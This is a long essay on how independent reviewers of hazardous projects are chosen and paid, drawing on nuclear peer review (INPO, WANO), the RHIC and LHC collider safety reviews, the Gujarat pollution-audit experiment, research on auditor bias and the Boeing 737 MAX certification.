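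Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that these rules are still widely misunderstood. Companies assume that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 is also acceptable at SIL 3, and many discover the mistake late in a project, when the assessors are already part of the team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in finding such mistakes, but its reading of the rules agrees with the draft. The next edition is likely to be more detailed. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's definitions, adds definitions for levels of independence, and IEC has also drafted an annex of requirements on the subject.

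In this system, independence does not make up for a lack of competence. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an assessment depends more on the assessor's technical knowledge than an audit of procedures does. The assessment also covers whether the requirements were right, which ordinary acceptance testing does not. For example, a gas detector might meet its specification even though the specification put it at the wrong end of the room.

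### Review by rival companies

The people best able to judge a plant often work for its competitors. The American nuclear industry began to use them systematically as reviewers after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had made a similar mistake when a valve stuck open there in 1977, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

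A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny urged the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Before the end of 1979, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching the plant at work and comparing it with the best in the industry. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

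Only the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, so INPO's influence comes largely from the chief executives, who learn the ratings at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating has to face the heads of the other companies. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

Nuclear companies have a strong reason to review one another strictly, even though reviewers from the same industry might be expected to be lenient. An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, and American law makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation if the damage is large enough. For this reason, the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A cold store has less to fear from a rival's ammonia leak, so peer reviews there might be more lenient.

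Rees's account of Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, shows both the strength and the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and within months the company's two most senior executives had left. The company made these drastic changes only after a regulator had used its legal powers.

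The industry's record improved greatly in INPO's first two decades. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. It's hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service.

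INPO's teams have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, through INPO visits and NRC inspections.

Critics object most to INPO's secrecy, because INPO doesn't publish its ratings or its reports on individual plants. Its defenders reply that plant staff speak more frankly to visitors who won't repeat their words in public, and that a company will invite harsher criticism if opponents can't use that criticism in court. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them.

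The argument from frankness is plausible, but the public has to take a great deal on trust. INPO and its members can judge how reliable a good rating is by comparing it with the plant's later troubles, but people who live near the plant cannot. INPO could perhaps publish old ratings, or industry-wide totals, with little harm to frankness.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work internationally. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and it now covers almost all the world's commercial reactors. It too sends teams from other companies and keeps their reports confidential. Its reviews concentrated on how well staff ran a plant until 2011, when a tsunami overwhelmed Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant owned by a WANO member. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning and aspects of plant design.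 Experienced operators are well placed to notice poor operation, but other specialists are needed to judge how high a sea wall should be.

### Weighing distance against knowledge

The chance that a reviewer exposes a flaw is the chance of noticing it multiplied by the chance of reporting it once noticed. Suppose an engineer on the ammonia project would notice 60% of serious flaws but report only half of those, because she has to keep working with her colleagues, while an outsider would notice 30% and report them all. Each would expose 30% of the serious flaws, so neither is obviously the better choice.

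If they review the tank separately, and what one notices doesn't depend on what the other notices, together they expose 51% of the flaws. If the outsider also interviews the engineer in private and she tells him everything she has noticed, he can report those flaws along with the ones he found, and the figure rises to 72%. Even if she holds something back, the interview could expose more flaws than a second outsider would.

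This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to people as well as documents. Under IEC 61508, assessors must have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment, but the time available may limit how much they learn. In the university course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen estimates that one or two people typically spend a few days preparing an assessment and another day or two on the visit and interviews. They check only selected documents. Assessors could easily find a missing calculation this way, but they are less likely to learn that the night shift silences an alarm unless someone mentions it.

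INPO's visits are longer, and the operators it borrows know from their own plants which questions to ask. This works because many companies run similar reactors, so a plant's reviewers can be experts without having helped to design it. The industry can also spare them. When there is only one machine of its kind, the people who understand it best may all have helped to build it or be waiting to use it.

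## When nearly every expert has a stake: the particle-collider reviews

A particle collider crashes two beams of particles together so that physicists can study the debris. Between 1999 and 2008, physicists reviewed whether such a machine might destroy the Earth. The first reviews covered the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The later ones covered the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Hardly anyone except particle physicists could check the arguments, and most particle physicists wanted the machines to run.

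### The letter about Brookhaven

In July 1999, as Brookhaven prepared to start RHIC, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared it might create a black hole. As Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but that RHIC might conceivably produce something called a strangelet, although he thought a disaster implausible. The press took up the question, and before the end of the month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

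Atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many quarks of a third kind, called strange. If such a lump were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. In the worst case, this would continue until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

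Marburger asked the four to gather into one report "the arguments that address the safety" of each disaster scenario. That is closer to asking for a summary of the case for safety than for an attempt to refute it. The four finished in September and saw no reason to delay RHIC. The published version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make a strangelet, and the strangelet must be negatively charged. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. They doubted that a collision could make a strangelet, for example, because strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot.

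### The cosmic-ray argument

The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, particles that fly through space at close to the speed of light, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, so if such collisions could start a catastrophe, one should have happened already. Jaffe and colleagues expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in its lifetime. Their figures imply that the Moon has had about 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies or above, a hundred billion times as many.

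The difficulty is that collider and cosmic-ray collisions can leave new particles moving at different speeds. Two identical cars that crash head-on stop where they meet, but a car that hits a parked one pushes it down the road. Collider beams meet head-on, so a new particle may come out almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits something stationary, so the new particle keeps moving at great speed. A strangelet made that way on the Moon might break up against other nuclei before it could slow down and absorb them, whereas one made at RHIC might survive. In that case, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

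Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, tried to close this gap in 1999. They considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would eventually drift into a forming star and convert it, in an explosion that would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. The three theorists used this rate to derive their limit of two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

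This argument had a gap as well. A strangelet might last more than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to be dangerous at RHIC, and still decay in space long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues thank Wagner, whose letter had started the controversy, for correspondence on this point. They also thank Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) describes several ways the limits could fail but does not address the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They thought these assumptions were contrived and relied mainly on theory.

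Kent also found that both groups, seven physicists in all, had misinterpreted their own probabilities. According to Johnson, the CERN theorists concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a risk of two in a billion per year would add up to a 63% chance of disaster over that time. The Brookhaven group had described a limit of one in 5,000 as a comfortable margin. After hearing from Kent, they recalculated and stopped trying to say what level of risk was acceptable. The probabilities were upper limits rather than estimates, and the physics didn't depend on them, but laypeople needed them more than any other part of the papers.

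### How the grounds for safety changed

Jaffe and colleagues dismissed black holes in a few lines. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to make one by a factor of 10²², and they called a collider anywhere near the threshold "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. They assumed, like almost everyone, that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two groups of theorists pointed out that gravity could be far stronger at short distances if space has extra dimensions too small to notice. On that assumption, the LHC, already under construction, might make a black hole every second. One of the theorists was Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

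CERN's director-general asked six physicists for a new study, which came out in 2003. They accepted that the LHC would make black holes if the new theories were right, but concluded that the holes would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that small ones lose it fastest. Most physicists accept this, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it was still an "open question" whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point, since physics would have to be very weird for the holes not to evaporate. But a safety case that depended on evaporation now needed more support, and in 2007 CERN's management set up another group.

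According to Johnson, physicists offered each argument with complete confidence, quietly abandoned it when someone exposed a weakness, and offered the next one with the same confidence. The 1999 dismissal of black holes fits this description, because it lasted only two years and failed for a reason that the physicists who made it could hardly have foreseen. The evaporation argument fits less well, because CERN's next report kept it and added two more arguments in case it failed.

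### The three layers of the black-hole argument

For its analysis of black holes, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied on a long paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist who also co-wrote the review.

The first is that the black holes would decay. Hawking's calculation is one reason to expect this, but there is a more general one. If two quarks can combine to form a tiny black hole, quantum mechanics implies that the hole can turn back into such particles about as readily as it formed.

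Suppose this is wrong and the holes are stable. Most would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do. Matter slows charged objects, so billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun by now. Both are still here, so charged black holes must be harmless or impossible to make, and a dangerous hole would have to be neutral. The known process by which a hole could lose its charge relies on principles much like those behind Hawking radiation, so it would probably fail if the radiation did. A stable, neutral black hole would need one exception to known physics to keep it from evaporating and another to remove its charge.

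The last layer allows for both exceptions. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay, so the Earth's survival so far doesn't show that the slow one would be harmless. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast such a hole would grow. Because it would be far smaller than an atom, it would rarely meet anything to absorb. If there are seven or more dimensions, counting time as one, the Earth would last for billions of years. With only five, the hole might consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years, which they did not consider reassuring enough.

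They therefore looked for something dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields may slow cosmic rays too much before impact. White dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, also have magnetic fields, but Giddings and Mangano identified eight with the right mass, age and field strength. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars should have been destroyed long ago. Johnson points out that the data on five of the eight came from a single paper, and that the astronomers who measured them did not know anyone would use their results in a safety case.

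Giddings and Mangano tested a convenient argument based on neutron stars and found it inadequate, which is some evidence that they were not merely collecting favourable arguments. But they stopped when they found an argument that worked, and nobody knows what CERN would have done if there had been no suitable white dwarfs.

### What survival can't show

The cosmic-ray argument had another flaw, which the early reviewers missed. If natural collisions destroyed 99.9% of planets within a few billion years, everyone alive to consider the question would live on one of the other 0.1% and would observe that their planet had survived. They would observe the same thing if such collisions were harmless, so we can't tell from the Earth's survival alone whether the collisions are dangerous.

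The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. By then, as Ord and colleagues note, RHIC had run for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report. Tegmark and Bostrom also repaired the argument. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. Using a model of when planets form, they calculated that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion still held, but it now depended on that model as well as on the original analysis.

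This objection largely doesn't apply to the white dwarf argument, because astronomers would still be here to notice if distant stars had vanished. It applies fully to a third fear, that a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see this coming or report it afterwards. Yet in 2008 Ellis and colleagues argued that the continued existence of the universe rules it out. They did not cite Tegmark and Bostrom, whose paper had appeared three years earlier.

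### Who the reviewers were

| Review | Reviewers | Connection with the colliders |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999 | Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss, Frank Wilczek | Brookhaven's director chose them; Wilczek had already called a disaster implausible in print |
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999 | Three theorists at CERN | CERN planned similar collisions at the LHC |
| CERN, 2003 | Six physicists, one of them from CERN | CERN's director-general commissioned the study |
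| CERN, 2008 | John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev, Urs Wiedemann | At least four worked in CERN's Theory Division |
| Panel of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber, Fabio Zwirner | Their committee advises CERN on its research programme |

The experts' interests did not always favor a finding of safety. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) remarks that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, so CERN's three theorists might have gained by finding a danger. But a strangelet danger at RHIC would also have been bad for CERN's own collider, the LHC.

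Sources differ on where the 2008 report's five authors worked. Johnson places all five in CERN's Theory Division, and Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) describes them all as "of CERN". CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008) also names the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a Russian institute. Santa Barbara was Giddings's university, but he was not an author of the report. The revised report's title page lists four authors in the Theory Division and Tkachev at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. According to Johnson, the September 2008 revision removed a CERN affiliation that Tkachev had in the first version, and another of his papers from that year also gives it. Whether or not Tkachev is counted as a CERN author, this was mainly an insider review, because the other four were in CERN's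 Theory Division.

Mangano co-wrote both the black-hole paper and the report that relied on it. Giddings did not work for CERN while writing the paper, but CERN had granted him a visiting post in 2006, and he held it in 2009.

The last check came from outside CERN's staff. The president of CERN's Council, which represents the member states, asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an "independent opinion", according to its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. A panel of five examined the LSAG report and the black-hole paper. The full committee of 20 then unanimously approved the panel's conclusion, CERN Courier reported.

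These were distinguished physicists who did not answer to CERN's management. But their committee advises CERN on its scientific programme, so they had some connection to the decisions that led to the LHC. In making the safety case, Ellis and colleagues also cite two of the five members, 't Hooft for the argument that black holes can decay back into the particles that made them, and Braun-Munzinger for the model behind the comparison with a furnace. The two men were well qualified to judge whether CERN had used their results correctly, but they were poor choices to check whether those results were wrong.

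### "A foregone conclusion"

In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that he found it interesting to work out why each new speculation posed no risk, but that the answer always came back to cosmic rays. The interviewer asked whether the safety reviews were therefore only a curiosity. Ellis agreed, and Johnson quotes his reply: "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews. They are a foregone conclusion". Ellis added that the community still had the right to expect CERN to show that the arguments were valid.

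Johnson thinks this seems to confirm that the result CERN wanted drove the research. A kinder reading is that Ellis considered the cosmic-ray argument so strong that no new speculation could overturn it, just as a mathematician may be sure that another proposal for squaring the circle will fail. He probably meant this, since he had just mentioned the argument. The attitude is still worrying in a reviewer, because someone who is certain that an argument holds has little reason to look for a case in which it doesn't. Giddings and Mangano had found such a case when they showed that the Earth might not stop a neutral black hole.

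CERN was equally firm in public. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. He explained that quantum mechanics gives a pen a very small chance of falling through a table, which never happens, but that the public understands "very small" differently. That is a weak reason to say "zero" about the LHC, because the argument that it is safe may contain a mistake.

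The wording also became stronger as the safety case moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the 2008 report found "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee spoke of "proof".

### Were there any disinterested experts?

Johnson argues that traditional risk assessment depends on experts, and that there may have been no experts without a stake in the LHC. CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and Johnson describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances. Many also remembered the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending $2 billion. Physicists lost their jobs, and those in the field concluded that they had to stick together. The theoretical physicist Francesco Calogero wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had discussed RHIC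 with seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity.

Physicists who badly want an experiment to go ahead are more likely to accept a reassuring assumption too easily than to hide a danger, since they would die too if the Earth were destroyed, and no career is worth that. None of this means that anyone hid a danger.

CERN's defence is that anyone competent could check the physics, and that many people did. According to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, anonymous experts in astrophysics and particle physics reviewed Giddings and Mangano's paper before *Physical Review D* published it. Bodies within the American and German physical societies endorsed the 2008 report, as did Britain's Institute of Physics. CERN also quotes a long list of eminent supporters, including several Nobel laureates. The list is less independent than it looks, since it includes Wilczek and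 the members of the Scientific Policy Committee. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, is also on the list. Ellis told colleagues that Rees had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, and that he had then approached Rees and "extracted" a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk.

Work that could have produced a different result is better evidence than an endorsement. Three physicists in Frankfurt and Darmstadt did their own analysis of what could happen to a black hole and found no physically sensible path to disaster. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues said in advance that a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of their furnace model. CERN reports that the first such data, in 2011, confirmed the main parts of the argument.

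The critics furthest from the field did not always understand it. Otto Rössler, a German pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole from the LHC might destroy the Earth in slightly more than five years. Two specialists in gravity replied that he had misunderstood general relativity. The LHC came close to its design energy in 2015, so his forecast now looks wrong. But the time since then is almost no evidence against a black hole that needs 300,000 years to grow.

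On this evidence, the reviews were weak in several ways, but their conclusion was very probably right. The selection of CERN's reviewers and Ellis's remark are reasons to give the reviewers' approval of the LHC less weight, but neither weakens the argument from white dwarfs. Because the physics arguments are public, a reader can be persuaded by them without relying much on the reviewers' verdict. A reader who can't follow the physics has little else to rely on.

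### A better panel

Johnson's own account suggests that competent outsiders existed, though they were scarce. Kent corrected the probabilities, Calogero understood the physics well enough to criticise the reports, and Unruh was an authority on whether black holes evaporate. Any of them could have sat on a panel, with the CERN theorists as witnesses to explain the case and answer questions.

Ord and colleagues argued that a fuller assessment of the LHC would need an interdisciplinary group, with expertise beyond theoretical physics. The known errors indicate which expertise would have helped. A statistician would probably have stopped anyone from calling RHIC safe for 500 million years. A philosopher who studied observation selection effects might have noticed in 1999 what Bostrom and Tegmark noticed in 2005. An astronomer who measured white dwarfs could have judged how far to trust the figures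 for those eight stars. At least one physicist could have served as a red team, as Kent more or less did on his own initiative.

Most members of such a panel would have had to take parts of the argument on trust, and people from different fields can spend months learning one another's vocabulary. The panel would also have needed to start early. The black-hole question arose in 2001, but the second CERN report appeared in June 2008, two months before the laboratory hoped to inject the first beams. By then the machine had cost billions of dollars, and a panel that asked for another year would have kept thousands of physicists waiting.

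## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

CERN employed most of the people who wrote its safety reports, partly because so few others could do the work. Companies often choose and pay their own reviewers even when competent outsiders are easy to find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

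### How hiring favours lenient reviewers

Suppose two honest consulting firms review safety cases for ammonia tanks. The strict firm performs like the searching reviewers in the earlier example. The lenient firm performs like the insiders, who missed four times as many flawed cases but objected to half as many sound ones. A company with a weak safety case will prefer the lenient firm, but so will a company with a sound one, because it halves the risk of a mistaken objection. If 10% of cases are flawed and every company hires the lenient firm, an approved case has an 8.6% chance of being flawed. If a regulator assigned the two firms at random, the figure would be 5.7%, with no change in either firm's methods.

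The consultants are also likely to adapt. A strict firm that keeps losing clients has a reason to relax its standards, and a consultant who wants the next contract may leave out an awkward finding on purpose. He may also give the client the benefit of every doubt while believing he is being fair. The threat of punishment might deter deliberate omissions but is less likely to correct a bias he doesn't know he has.

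### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that cheated, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

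But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulators, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable.

The researchers and the board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took the 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits, most of them textile mills, and put a random half under new rules.

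| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

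For the repeat measurements, staff from engineering colleges visited the same chimney or outlet, typically ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants. Near the end of the second year, they did the same at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

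Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. They reported 73% of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that band and 59% were above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

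Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits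 hardly changed.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was slightly over it. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others very little reason to do so.

### Which of the reforms worked?

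The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. If an auditor receives a higher fee but nobody checks the work, he can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If the plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional checks. Random assignment will achieve little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

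Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers had not randomised the timing of the bonus, but they found no similar jump at the other plants.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but in 2019 it was still reading the audit reports itself instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Nobody knows how much of the gain in accuracy remains without the repeat measurements. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but made no changes.

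### What carries over to rare disasters

The experiment could expose false reports because anyone with the right equipment could measure the same chimney again, but there is no equivalent measurement for the probability that an ammonia tank will burst. If a reviewer puts that probability at one in 100,000 a year and the true figure is one in 1,000, the tank will most likely still go decades without bursting, and the error will go unnoticed. A regulator can't pay the reviewer for accuracy because it doesn't know the true figure either.

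The Gujarat auditors also knew how to take the measurements. The new rules only had to give them a reason to do it and to report the results honestly. The engineers who reviewed the Fermilab magnet missed the force that broke it because nobody had thought of it, so random assignment and a fixed fee would not have helped them.

Even so, random assignment and fixed fees can stop a company from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and neither requires anyone to know the true risk. Repeat checks can work for the parts of a safety case that have a right answer, such as the capacity of a relief valve. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical proposal in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this by planting a known mistake in a practice safety case. This would show how often reviewers catch that kind of mistake, but not how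 often they catch kinds the regulator hasn't thought of.

### Bias that reviewers don't notice

An auditor who invents a reading knows he has done so. A safety case reviewer more often has to judge uncertain evidence, and can be biased without realizing it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems to which the rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Both groups saw the same accounts, but the auditors working for the company approved them 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

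The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client, earned nothing from the company and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". A real client could well have more influence, though answers to a questionnaire may not reflect what auditors do at work.

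A second experiment, by Moore and colleagues, tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. The 112 volunteers played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. After reporting to their clients, the advisers privately gave the researchers their own estimates of the company's value. They could earn $3 if their estimate came close to that of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers still gave an average of $17.6 million, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers realised that their role had influenced them, but their estimates of the effect accounted for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

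Some of the advisers received a fixed fee, and others a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but a fixed fee evidently did not make people impartial. A reviewer whom the client appoints may still see the case from the client's side, even when his pay doesn't depend on the answer.

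Disclosing a conflict of interest may not solve the problem either. In an article that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that investors can't work out how much to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that disclosure could even make the auditor more biased.

Bazerman and two colleagues had gone further in 1997 and called it psychologically impossible for auditors to stay objective under the usual arrangements. King's *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* challenges this. In his experiment, the bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to serve the group's goals. Strong professional loyalty might therefore protect a reviewer. But the same pressure could make the bias worse if the group the reviewer most wants to please is the company under review.

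### Do reviewers guard their reputations?

Economists object to this pessimism because an approval is only worth buying if other people believe it, so a reviewer who approves anything will eventually have nothing to sell. A company that needs to convince investors or insurers may choose the strict firm and pay extra for it, contrary to the example of the two consultants. A large audit firm also could lose far more from a scandal than from one client leaving. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

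But the price of an audit there was still too low to cover the measurements, because most plants wanted a document for the regulator and did not need anyone to believe it. Credit ratings show a similar weakness, although a few well-known agencies dominate that market. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

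Reputation is an even weaker safeguard against rare disasters. Suppose a consultant approves 100 flawed safety cases over his career, each with a one in a thousand chance of leading to a disaster. There is a 90% chance that none of them does. But his clients learn how lenient he is as soon as he finishes each review.

### Other ways to appoint and pay

Rotation limits how long a reviewer can depend on one client. Gujarat's old rules forced a plant to change its audit firm after three years, but auditors still falsified readings, perhaps because the plant also chose the next firm. Each new reviewer also has to learn the plant from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex.

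If reviewers are paid from a common fund, their fee doesn't depend on their verdict. An industry could pay a levy into the fund regardless of how the reviews turned out, and this might also work for evaluators of AI models. Someone still has to decide the size of the fund, and if the companies decide it together, they could keep it too small for thorough reviews.

Random assignment needs a pool of reviewers who are all competent. India has enough environmental engineers to assign them at random, but only a handful of people may understand a new kind of reactor. In that case, the regulator could choose the reviewer and charge the company, or the company could propose someone and the regulator could hold a veto, as the UK's nuclear regulator does over members of safety committees.

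Insurers have a financial reason to find faults before an accident. American insurers have inspected the boilers they cover since the nineteenth century, because they have to pay if one explodes. This incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $500 billion. Insurers also compete for customers, who may prefer an insurer that inspects less closely.

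### Boeing's employees as the regulator's reviewers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new American airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check all the details, and the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. For decades the FAA individually appointed the engineers who did this work at Boeing, and they reported to the FAA although Boeing paid them. In 2009 Boeing joined a newer scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which the company chose the engineers and its managers supervised them.

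The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. After bad readings from that sensor, it forced down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

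The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the certification. Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and inadequate oversight by the FAA, which they considered subject to regulatory capture.

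Boeing was in a hurry to deliver the aircraft. Managers put up "countdown clocks" to remind staff of the schedule, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), and the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. House investigators found that some employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but that nobody told the agency.

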